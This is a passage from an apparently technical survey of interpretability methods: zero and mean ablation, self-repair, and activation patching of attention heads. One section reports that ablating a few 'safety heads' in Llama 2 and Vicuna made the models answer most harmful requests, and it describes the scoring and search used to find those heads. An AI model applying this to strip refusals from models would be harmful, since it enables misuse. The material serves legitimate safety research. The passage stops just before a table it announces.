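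*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found this pattern for individual units, which are smaller than heads. In five model families with averages near zero, the effects of zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The two methods can also give similar results for heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on school maths problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. General performance fell by 1.0% with either method.

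An informal experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B had a very different outcome. It measured how each head in one layer affected a learned feature that responds to repeated words. Zeroing head 3 cut the feature's activity by 57%, the largest effect of any head. Mean-ablating head 3 instead raised the activity by 7%, and head 2, which had made almost no difference when zeroed, now had the largest effect. Someone who tried only zero ablation would have concluded that head 3 drives the feature.

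The two results are compatible. The feature may need the constant part of head 3's output, or the sudden absence of that part may disrupt the feature. But the head's proposed role was to signal when a word has been repeated, and such a signal has to vary between prompts. Mean ablation removes that variation, so its result is strong evidence against the role. The experiment covered one layer of one model, so it can't show how common such reversals are.

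Mean ablation is not always the more useful test. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!*, mean-ablating either five supposed reasoning heads or five comparison heads lowered a maths score from about 60 to about 50. The researchers switched to zero ablation, which they describe as a deliberately aggressive test of removal. A clearer separation between the two groups doesn't show that zero ablation is the better measure, because the groups may have mattered equally. The choice of ablation can also change results for whole circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports an advantage for certain circuits that was statistically significant under resampling but not under mean ablation, and that vanished under zero ablation.

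### Safety heads in Llama 2 and Vicuna

The best-known use of ablation to study refusal is *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2024). It compares two ways of ablating a head, making its attention uniform and scaling its output to almost nothing, in Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b, two chat models built on the same base model.

To find important heads for a harmful request *q*, they defined the Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships:

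$$\text{Ships}(q, h) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(q)\,\|\,p_{\setminus h}(q)\big)$$

The two terms are the model's probabilities for its next token with the head intact and with it ablated. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if they are identical and grows the more they differ. It doesn't measure the direction of the change, so a head whose removal garbles the text can also score highly. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from them probably makes an answer more likely. They checked this by generating replies.

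Flattening the attention of the highest-scoring head for each request raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 2 answered from 4% to 64%, and the share that Vicuna answered from 27% to 55%. A reply counted as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases and was neither very short nor repetitive. The length and repetition filters exclude much broken text. But because the measure otherwise depends on the absence of refusal phrases, a fluent reply that misses the point or an indirectly worded refusal would still count as harmful.

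The best head for one request may not be the best for another, so they also wrote a version of Ships for a whole dataset. They collect the last layer's residual stream for all the harmful requests, stack the vectors into a matrix, and use singular value decomposition to find the main patterns of variation across requests. They then ablate a head, repeat the calculation, and measure the angle $\phi_r$ between each old pattern and its new counterpart:

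$$\text{Ships}(Q, h) = \sum_r \phi_r$$

A large total means that ablating the head changed how the model represents these requests. The change need not concern refusal.

A search called Sahara uses this score to build a group of heads. It ablates each of the 1,024 heads separately, keeps the one with the largest effect, then ablates each remaining head together with the first, and continues until the group has about five. Computing the score does not require generating text, so the search took 6 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 850 hours for ablating each head and generating full replies. The search is greedy, meaning it never revisits an earlier choice, so it can miss two heads that have a large effect together but little on their own.

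The gap between the two kinds of ablation is the important result for explaining what the heads do. This table gives the rise in the share of harmful requests answered, averaged over groups of one to five heads.

| Model | Requests | Uniform attention | Output scaled down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Malicious Instruct | +0.68 | +0.02 |
| Llama 2 | JailbreakBench | +0.63 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna | Malicious Instruct | +0.11 | +0.13 |
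| Vicuna | JailbreakBench | +0.33 | +0.08 |

In Llama 2, flattening attention in a few heads removed most refusals, while scaling the output of a few heads to nearly zero did almost nothing. The comparison is inexact because the columns probably describe different heads. The researchers appear to have ranked the heads separately for each method, and the two top-ten lists for Llama 2 barely overlapped. The gap also disappears for Vicuna on one dataset, and when Zhou and colleagues chose heads separately for each request in Llama 2, scaling raised the rate by 0.22 and 0.30.

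### Extraction or disturbance

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads extract crucial information from the prompt. If so, a head with flattened attention can't pick out the harmful part of a request, and the model fails to detect the harm. They suggest that scaling has less effect because other parts of the model hold overlapping information, a possibility related to self-repair.

In the toy head, flattening the attention leaves 0.67 of the head's push towards refusal, and zeroing the output leaves none. If a head supports refusal through what it writes, zeroing should weaken refusal at least as much as flattening, but in Llama 2 it weakened refusal less. This could happen if the flattened head's new output pushed against refusal or disrupted later layers, which would be spoofing in Li and Janson's sense.

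One known way this can happen is that a head attends to a default token and so writes almost nothing. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) call such a head dormant in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* and show that the default is usually the first token. In Llama-2-7B, the base model of both chat models, they found a head that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text.

Suppose a dormant head gives the opening token a weight of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. At a weight of 1, the opening token would contribute nothing to refusal, and each of the others would contribute −2. The head's normal contribution is therefore −0.06, and deleting it makes almost no difference. Uniform attention raises the three tokens' weights to 0.25 each, which changes the head's contribution to −1.5. Refusal gets weaker, so the head looks like a safety head even though it normally has almost no effect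 on refusal.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied a model that answers questions about images. They forced sets of 100 heads to attend either to the picture with the right answer or to a wrong one. This often changed the model's answer, but no set of specially chosen heads did better than random heads from the same layers. When they instead stopped heads from attending to the image at all, the two best sets far outperformed 250 random sets. Blocking attention was therefore much better at finding the heads the model normally needs, since redirecting attention can change the output through other heads.

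Some of Zhou and colleagues' results are evidence against a general disturbance of the model. They flattened all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 one at a time and found that most made no noticeable difference, and the same few heads stood out on two datasets. Ablating the safety heads also only slightly reduced performance on five tests of reading and reasoning. These results rule out that flattening any head breaks the model, but a particular head could still write something that interferes with refusal when its attention is flattened. In a few examples with a long system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) forbidding harmful content, the altered model neither refused nor answered but repeated part of that prompt, which looks more like confusion than a failure to notice danger.

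Zhou and colleagues also put the base model's attention weights into Llama-2-7b-chat and left everything else unchanged. The hybrid refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the normal chat model, so refusal can't depend much on how safety training changed the attention weights. This fits the earlier finding by Weng and colleagues that harmfulness is already detectable in base models and that assistant training increases the MLP layers' contribution to refusal. If the safety heads do extract something, it is probably a general property of the text that they learned to extract before safety training and that the rest of the chat model learned to act on.

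Two measurements would help decide between the readings. The first is the size of each head's normal output on harmful requests. If it is close to zero, the head can't be passing on much information. The second is the effect of replacing a head's attention with its own average pattern instead of a uniform one. A dormant head would still attend to the first token, so its apparent importance should vanish, whereas a head that locates the harmful part of the prompt could no longer do so. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made this comparison in other models and found that average and uniform patterns gave the same result, so the effect of uniform attention isn't always due to its being unusual. For Llama 2, the published results establish that changing these heads can stop refusals, but they are weak evidence that the heads normally produce refusals.

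### Learning which heads to remove

Testing heads one at a time has another weakness. If two heads can each support a behaviour alone, removing either does nothing and both look irrelevant. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, deal with this by fitting a setting for every head at once. Each head gets a gate *G* between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They freeze the model's own weights and adjust the gates to minimise

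$$L(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{h} \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

The first term rewards correct predictions of the target text *y*. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases as a gate opens, so a positive $\lambda$ rewards open gates and a negative one rewards closed gates. This second term is weak and mainly moves gates that don't affect the predictions.

Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$. From that result they fit them again in two separate runs, one with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates open and gives $G^+$, and one with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them closed and gives $G^-$. A facilitating head's gate stays open when pushed closed, so its score is $G^-$. An interfering head's gate stays closed when pushed open, so its score is $1 - G^+$. An irrelevant head's gate moves in whichever direction it is pushed, so its score is $G^+(1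 - G^-)$. For example, a head with $G^+ = 0.95$ and $G^- = 0.05$ has an irrelevance score of about 0.90.

The labels correctly predicted the effects of removing heads in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing facilitating heads made the right answers less likely, removing interfering heads made them more likely, and removing irrelevant heads had little effect. But the labels were often unstable. Across ten fits on a set of grammar tasks, 68% to 73% of heads were labelled facilitating at least once, but at most 1.5% were labelled facilitating every time. On maths problems, 18% to 38% were labelled facilitating every time.

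Nam and colleagues take this to mean that a model contains several groups of heads, each of which can do the task on its own, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. For grammar at least, it makes little sense to call a head facilitating without saying which other heads were active. A facilitating head also doesn't have to carry information about the prompt. The gates shrink outputs towards zero, so a head may have a high score because later layers rely on the constant part of its output.

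A contrastive version of the method reveals a little more about what heads do. It fits one set of gates to preserve performance on one version of a task while destroying it on another. In one experiment, the gates preserved the model's ability to learn from examples but disrupted its ability to follow written instructions. On turning singular nouns into plurals, a task not used to fit the gates, accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to 0% with instructions. The same approach might separate heads that a model needs to refuse harmful requests from heads that make it refuse harmless ones, though Nam and colleagues did not study refusal. They state that their method identifies which heads matter, but not why they matter or what they compute.

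### Controls

The first check is that the code removes the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's final output. The layer has mixed the heads' outputs by that stage, so the slice contains part of every head's output. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

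The measure must also be sensitive enough to show the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got none of a set of sums right, so its accuracy on them couldn't fall. It got 99.5% of the copying task right, but accuracy there could stay high even if the right answer became much less probable. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer. For the same reason, a count of refusals should be reported with the refusal log-odds.

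The basic comparison is with removing random heads. Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half, where removing them worsened performance by an average of 0.412 nats per head. The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets of five had as large an effect as the chosen heads. Matching by layer was important because four of the five chosen heads were in the first two layers, where a disturbance passes through most of the network.

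One random set of heads isn't enough for a comparison. In Kadir and Sonntag's experiment on redirecting attention, individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so a single set could have made the chosen heads look either excellent or useless. Random sets can also be a weak comparison because some heads are inactive. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that, across 14 models, they could on average zero more than 12% of heads on a given prompt and keep accuracy on a broad exam within 1% of normal. The size of a head's output identified inactive heads better than its attention weights did, so a fairer comparison would use random heads whose outputs are similar in size to those of the chosen heads.

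Comparing against random heads doesn't help if the test uses the same measure that was used to select the heads, as happened with the refusal score in the refusal cliff experiment. Son and colleagues selected heads that contributed to a direction specific to refusals caused by a lack of knowledge, then showed that removing them usually lowered the projection onto that direction more than removing random heads did.

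Testing on unrelated tasks shows whether removing a head affects mainly the behaviour being studied or the model's performance in general. Removing Huang's five heads hurt copying more than arithmetic, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed at least as large a difference, and in a larger rerun about 27% did. The heads were clearly important for copying, but the experiment was not good evidence that they were specific to it. The *Compressed Sensing* result is more convincing because removing the five maths heads barely affected general performance, and removing five random heads lowered the score on the same maths problems by only about 6%. For a refusal head, the comparison should include harmless requests and ordinary language tasks.

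Researchers need to check fluency separately, especially when they remove many heads. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, models produced very short or incoherent text after losing around 200 heads. As one Qwen model lost more heads, its replies increasingly consisted of an apology and a statement that it didn't understand the request, rising from none of its replies with 50 heads removed to 46% with 200 removed. A list of refusal phrases would count those replies as refusals, and a judge of harmful content would call them safe, although the model had only lost the ability to follow the question. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the share of harmful requests answered typically peaked when they ablated three heads and then fell, because the model began to produce nonsense, which they counted as a failure to answer.

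## Heads that compensate for or oppose one another

When a researcher removes one head, the input to every later layer changes slightly, and some later components change their outputs in response. If these changes make up for the missing head, the model behaves almost as before and the head looks unimportant. This is called self-repair, and it could explain why scaling a few safety heads to almost nothing barely affected refusals in Llama 2. Opposition between heads can also hide their effects. Removing a whole group of heads may change very little if some push towards an answer and others push away from it.

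### Direct and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output. The total effect is the change in a logit when later components respond freely to the replacement. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its normal output. If $y$ is the logit on a normal run and $h'$ replaces the head's output $h$, then

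$$\text{TE} = y(h \to h') - y$$

$$\text{DE} = y(h \to h';\ \text{all else fixed}) - y$$

Ablation measures a head's total effect (TE), and direct logit attribution estimates its direct effect (DE). *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as TE − DE.

Suppose two heads sit in later layers than the toy refusal head. One is a backup head, which promotes refusal mainly when the refusal head doesn't. The other is an opposing head, which lowers the refusal logit, and lowers it more when earlier heads have raised it more.

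| Head | Contribution on a normal run | Contribution after removing the refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal head | +2.25 | 0 |
| Backup head | +0.10 | +1.30 |
| Opposing head | −0.80 | −0.35 |
| Total | +1.55 | +0.95 |

The direct effect of removing the refusal head is −2.25, but the total effect is only −0.60 because the backup head restores 1.20 and the opposing head restores 0.45 by opposing less strongly. Removing only the backup head causes a loss of about 0.10, so it appears inactive. If the opposing head writes nothing once the refusal and backup heads are both removed, removing both causes a loss of 1.55, more than twice the sum of the two separate losses.

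The difference between a head's total and direct effects reliably measures repair only when the head acts mostly on the output directly, because a head that acts through later layers can have a large total effect and no direct effect. Most heads act in both ways, so damage to later components can hide repair in the same measurement.

### Early measurements of self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found that a layer's total effect was smaller than its direct effect for most layers and prompts they tested in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

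In the examples McGrath and colleagues show, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer push harder towards the answer, while late MLP layers, which normally pushed against the top answer, pushed less. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Self-repair doesn't require dropout, which was one earlier guess at its cause, because Chinchilla's developers hadn't used it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break components by accident, which would encourage redundancy in the same way.

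Rushing and Nanda moved from whole layers to single heads, and from factual prompts to ordinary text. In Pythia-1B, an open model, they ablated each head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, then averaged the results over a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, as did heads in other model families. The amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For one head with a sizeable direct effect, that effect was almost useless for predicting the result of ablation.

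Part of the repair needed no response from any other head or MLP layer. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

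If a logit is 15, the direct effect is −0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, rescaling the original logit adds 0.30 and the rescaled direct effect subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as rough. Zero ablation can distort the scale especially strongly. In one head they examined, it sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been promoting that token.

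A few neurons in the last MLP layer, which normally pushed against the head's prediction, did some of the remaining repair by pushing less once the head was gone. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases tested, but in another model the neurons responsible differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to benefit from self-repair.

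### Copy suppression

Some of this opposition serves a useful purpose. Researchers had noticed that a few heads in GPT-2 small consistently lowered the logit of the right answer on narrow tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text and found that it mostly reduces mistaken repetition. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because the word has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

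The weights support this account. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, when the model was predicting a token, the head's QK circuit matched that token more strongly than any other. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten tokens that the OV circuit suppressed most. Both figures come from an idealised setting in which each position carries information about only one token.

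McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head did except copy suppression. They kept only its output from the source tokens that the model was most strongly predicting, and only the part of that output that lowered those tokens' logits. If $D_{\text{CS}}$ is the average KL divergence from the normal model after this change and $D_{\text{mean}}$ is the divergence after mean-ablating the head's direct effect, the share explained is

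$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{CS}}}{D_{\text{mean}}} = 76.9\%$$

This is unusually strong evidence for a role because it covers ordinary text and shows both what triggers the head and what it writes. The account doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head will act, and there is less evidence from other models. Removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, so the head may help keep the model's confidence accurate.

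Copy suppression causes self-repair as a side effect. If a researcher removes the heads that copy the right name, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, and the right name recovers some of its lost logit. On the name task, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads, which accounted for much of the rest, normally attended less to a name that earlier heads were already copying, and attended to it more once those heads were removed.

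A head that lowers refusal on a set of harmful requests could therefore have a general function unrelated to safety. It would be useful to check whether the refusal suppression heads that Yin and colleagues found also suppress other words that appear earlier in the text and that the model confidently predicts.

### Later measurements

The early studies used models from 2023 or before. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for opposition in newer models during runs where nothing was removed. In five of seven open model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly against the layer just before it. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was typically between −0.3 and −0.15, whereas independent random vectors with the same number of dimensions would almost never fall below −0.1. Doubling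 one layer's output made the next layer oppose it more, and removing it sometimes made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output.

This looks like self-repair, but it comes from a correction that operates all the time. That correction can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 has self-repair but lacked this pattern. The measurements also cover whole layers rather than individual heads. MLP layers seemed to do most of the correcting, while the outputs of different attention layers tended to agree.

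Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue more generally that self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed those neurons' activations in steps and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

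$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

A dose $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the activation on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. The slope $\gamma$ measures how the unit responds to the signal, and $b$ is the unit's contribution at $\lambda = 0$. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well.

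The equation can describe a backup that looks idle. For example, a unit with $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$ contributes 0 at the normal dose and 1 when the signal is neutral. The same fixed relationship produces both values, so the unit hasn't switched on in response to damage.

The equation also shows why different ablations produce different amounts of repair. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −5, far beyond a normal reversal. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +5, which exaggerates the signal for "false". Mean ablation would be close to neutral for this pair if the average were near 5, but it might not be for other pairs.

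Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because removing a head often shortens the residual stream, while swapping one natural activation for another need not. The evidence for the new account also comes mainly from neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues chose because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. In a smaller test on GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the equation, all with negative slopes. Standing opposition therefore explains a good deal of self-repair in these settings, but it is too early to extend that explanation to heads in general.

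Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models on the name task, removing enough heads from each to take away 0.5 logits of direct support for the right name. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits and so did slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, was still down about 0.38 logits. Suppressing heads normally took away about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model could recover more by reducing that suppression. The OPT family showed a similar trend. If the trend holds for refusal, single ablations will understate heads' contributions less in large models than the early studies imply, but none of these studies measured refusal.

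### Writers and cancellers

Opposition can hide heads' effects even when there is almost no self-repair. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied heads that respond to the examples in a prompt, using Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule, followed by a fifth pair for the model to label. One family of rules used comparisons, such as labelling a pair A if its numbers add up to more than 7, and the other used divisibility. Wang measured the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one.

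Wang first used direct logit attribution to shortlist 20 to 30 heads for each model and rule family, drawing partly on how much a head's contribution depended on the example labels. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same final question but different rules. Wang changed only the head's direct contribution to the answer and measured how far this moved the readout $R$ from its value under the changed rule towards its value under the original rule:

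$$d_h = \text{average over pairs of}\;\frac{R_h^{\text{direct}} - R^{\text{changed}}}{R^{\text{original}} - R^{\text{changed}}}$$

Wang labels heads with a statistically significant effect "writers", which support the right answer, if their $d_h$ is at least 0.05, and "cancellers", which oppose it, if their $d_h$ is −0.05 or below. After fixing these labels, Wang zeroed each group on 500 new prompts. In all six combinations of model and rule family, zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and zeroing the writers lowered it.

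The smallest model's results on the comparison rules show how opposing heads can disappear from a group measurement.

| Heads removed | Readout change, zero ablation | Readout change, mean ablation | Accuracy, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 54.6% |
| Writers | −0.25 | −0.34 | 49.4% |
| Cancellers | +0.29 | +0.29 | 61.4% |
| Both | 0.00 | −0.17 | 57.6% |

When all 14 heads were zeroed together, the two groups' opposing effects on the average readout nearly cancelled, so that average alone would make the heads look unimportant. In every combination, the effect of zeroing both groups was within 0.09 nats of the sum of their separate effects, so there was little sign of one group compensating for the other. The near-perfect cancellation depended on zero ablation; with mean ablation, removing both groups clearly hurt the readout.

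The new prompts make this a fair test of the signs, which Wang had assigned using other prompts and a different intervention. However, the models were poor at the task. Their normal accuracy was between 54.6% and 60.8%, where chance is 50%, so cancellers might matter less in a model that had learned the rules well.

The labels also don't carry over to every task. When Wang removed the same model's comparison-rule cancellers on a task that asks for the opposites of words, the right answer's logit fell by 1.56, which means the group strongly supported the right answer there, although it still opposed the right answer on questions about capital cities. "Canceller" therefore describes a group's effect on one task, and an explanation that gives these heads a general role would have to account for why the sign of their effect changes.

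Ranking heads by the size of their effect, without its sign, can mix up writers and cancellers. On the comparison rules, Wang's top 20 heads by absolute effect in each model included 9 of 14 cancellers but only 1 of 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, the balance reversed. The Ships score for safety heads also has no sign, so it could have the same problem.

### Joint ablation

The simplest way to expose a backup head is to remove it together with the head it replaces. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this on GPT-2 small's name task, where the right name normally leads by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main name-copying heads reduced that lead by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

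Trying every combination would take far too many runs, so Gong and colleagues start from a set of heads $S$ that a researcher already considers important. They score every other head $u$ by how much more its removal matters once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect}(u \mid S\ \text{removed}) - \text{effect}(u \mid S\ \text{present})$$

The effect here is the absolute change in the model's output. In the toy example, the backup's score is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Scoring the candidates takes two runs over the prompts for each one, plus two shared reference runs. For a model with 1,024 heads, that is about 2,050 runs, while testing every pair would take 523,776.

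On the name task, this score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model. Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can get the same value as an irrelevant head on any score that examines heads one at a time in the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the ranking no longer identified the backups, so disruption alone doesn't explain the result.

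The method needs a good starting set, and it doesn't always find a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing the components that four models used to represent whether something is alive, then searching again. The second search found no strong, compact replacement, though it could have missed one spread across many components.

Joint ablation also doesn't show how much each head contributes. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a group's effect equals the sum of its members' separate effects plus an interaction term, which can be negative, for every pair, triple and larger subset. On the name task, ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small did less damage than ablating only the 26 heads that researchers had identified as performing the task.

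### Freezing later components

Another approach is to remove a head while holding later components at their normal outputs. Freezing all of them gives the head's direct effect, and freezing only some shows how much those components were compensating. This takes one normal run to record the outputs and one more run for each test. Gupta and colleagues used this approach after removing similar amounts of direct support from each of six Pythia models. These are the results for three of them, in logits.

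| Parameters | Direct support removed | Loss with normal responses | Loss with backups frozen | Loss with backups and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, most of the repair came from the suppressing heads. In the largest model, freezing the backup heads added 0.30 to the loss, even though the contributions of all the remaining attention heads had risen by a net total of only 0.07. Some heads may have helped while others counteracted them, so a small net response doesn't rule out backup heads.

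The middle model's result is a reason for caution about freezing heads. With both kinds of head frozen, the loss was twice the direct support removed, so freezing did more than cancel the repair. Freezing combines outputs from a normal run with an altered residual stream, a state the model might never reach by itself. Freezing everything also hides the effects of any head that works through later layers.

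### Averaging over many combinations

Shapley values, from game theory, divide a group's result among its members. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies them to attention heads by giving each head an on/off gate. A head's value is its average contribution when researchers switch the heads on one at a time, over every possible order:

$$\varphi_h = \text{average over orders of}\;\big[V(A \cup h) - V(A)\big]$$

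Here $A$ is the set of heads already on and $V$ is the model's score, measured relative to its score with every head off. In the toy example, with only the refusal head and its backup included, the refusal head adds 1.45 if it is turned on first and 0.60 if it is turned on second, averaging about 1.03. The backup adds 0.95 or 0.10, averaging about 0.53. The two averages add up to the full 1.55, and the backup no longer appears to contribute almost nothing.

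An exact calculation for $N$ heads requires $2^N$ evaluations, which means 4,096 for one 12-head layer of GPT-2 small and an impossible number for a whole model with 1,024 heads. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) therefore describes a method that samples a limited number of orders, ignores combinations with fewer than half the heads left, and stops once the samples show with enough confidence whether a head's value is positive or negative. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) instead keeps only the effects of single heads and pairs, which misses any behaviour that depends on three or more heads together.

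Even an exact Shapley value doesn't distinguish a head that was active on a particular prompt from one that was only a backup. A head with a value near zero might be irrelevant, or it might help in some combinations of heads and hurt in others. For refusal, many of the combinations would also remove so many heads that the model's refusal score would mean little.

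## Causal tracing and activation patching

Ablation removes everything a head writes. If the model then refuses less often, it might have lost information about danger, the topic, or the presence of a request. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces a head's output on one prompt with the same head's output on another prompt that differs in one respect. If the answer changes, the head's output must reflect that difference in a form that later layers can use.

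### Three runs and a recovery score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the toy refusal head passes on information about harm. The clean prompt, so called because it produces the behaviour under study, asks how to poison a neighbour. The corrupted prompt asks how to invite one. The researcher measures the logit difference $L$ between a word that opens a refusal and a word that opens a helpful answer.

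1. In the clean run the model refuses, with $L = 4$, and the researcher saves the head's output.
2. In the corrupted run the model is about to help, with $L = -2$.
3. In the patched run the researcher repeats the corrupted prompt but replaces the head's output with the saved one, and $L$ rises to 1.

The recovery score is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}} = \frac{1-(-2)}{4-(-2)} = 0.5$$

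A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and several heads' scores need not add up to 1, because later layers respond to each patch. In this example the head recovers only half the gap, but that is enough to make the model lean towards refusing to help with an invitation.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a component could disrupt the model's handling of English, of landmarks or of locations in general. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation changes only the language. However, patching can't detect components that respond the same way to both prompts. A head that marks the end of the user's message could be essential to refusal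 and still score 0, because the user's message ends in both toy prompts.

The toy prompts also differ in more than harm, since only one contains an alarming word. A better corrupted prompt would be a question about treating poison ivy. If the head responds to the word "poison", its output should be similar on both prompts and the patch should recover little. If it responds to harmful intent, the outputs should differ and the patch could recover a lot. One pair of prompts rarely establishes a head's role, but several well-chosen pairs can rule out some candidates.

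### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, a way to estimate how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change of prompt, the intermediate variable is the head's output, and the outcome is the model's answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) trace the method's use in language models to work on gender bias by Vig and colleagues in 2020, who replaced key words with related ones.

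In 2022 Meng and colleagues introduced a variant called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. They took a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. They then restored clean activations one location at a time and checked whether "Paris" became more likely again. Restoring early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token had the largest effects, so they suggested that the model looks up the fact there. This result does not settle whether those layers are also the right place to edit the fact.

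"Causal tracing" has since become ambiguous. Some researchers use it only for the version with noise, and others use it for any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term.

### Sufficient heads and required heads

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting an output from the corrupted run into the clean run and checking whether the behaviour breaks. This is resample ablation with a deliberately chosen prompt instead of a random one. The two directions of patching can give opposite results.

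Suppose two heads support refusal, and the logit difference is again 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. In one model either head is enough to produce the refusal, while in another both are required. The table gives the logit difference after each patch.

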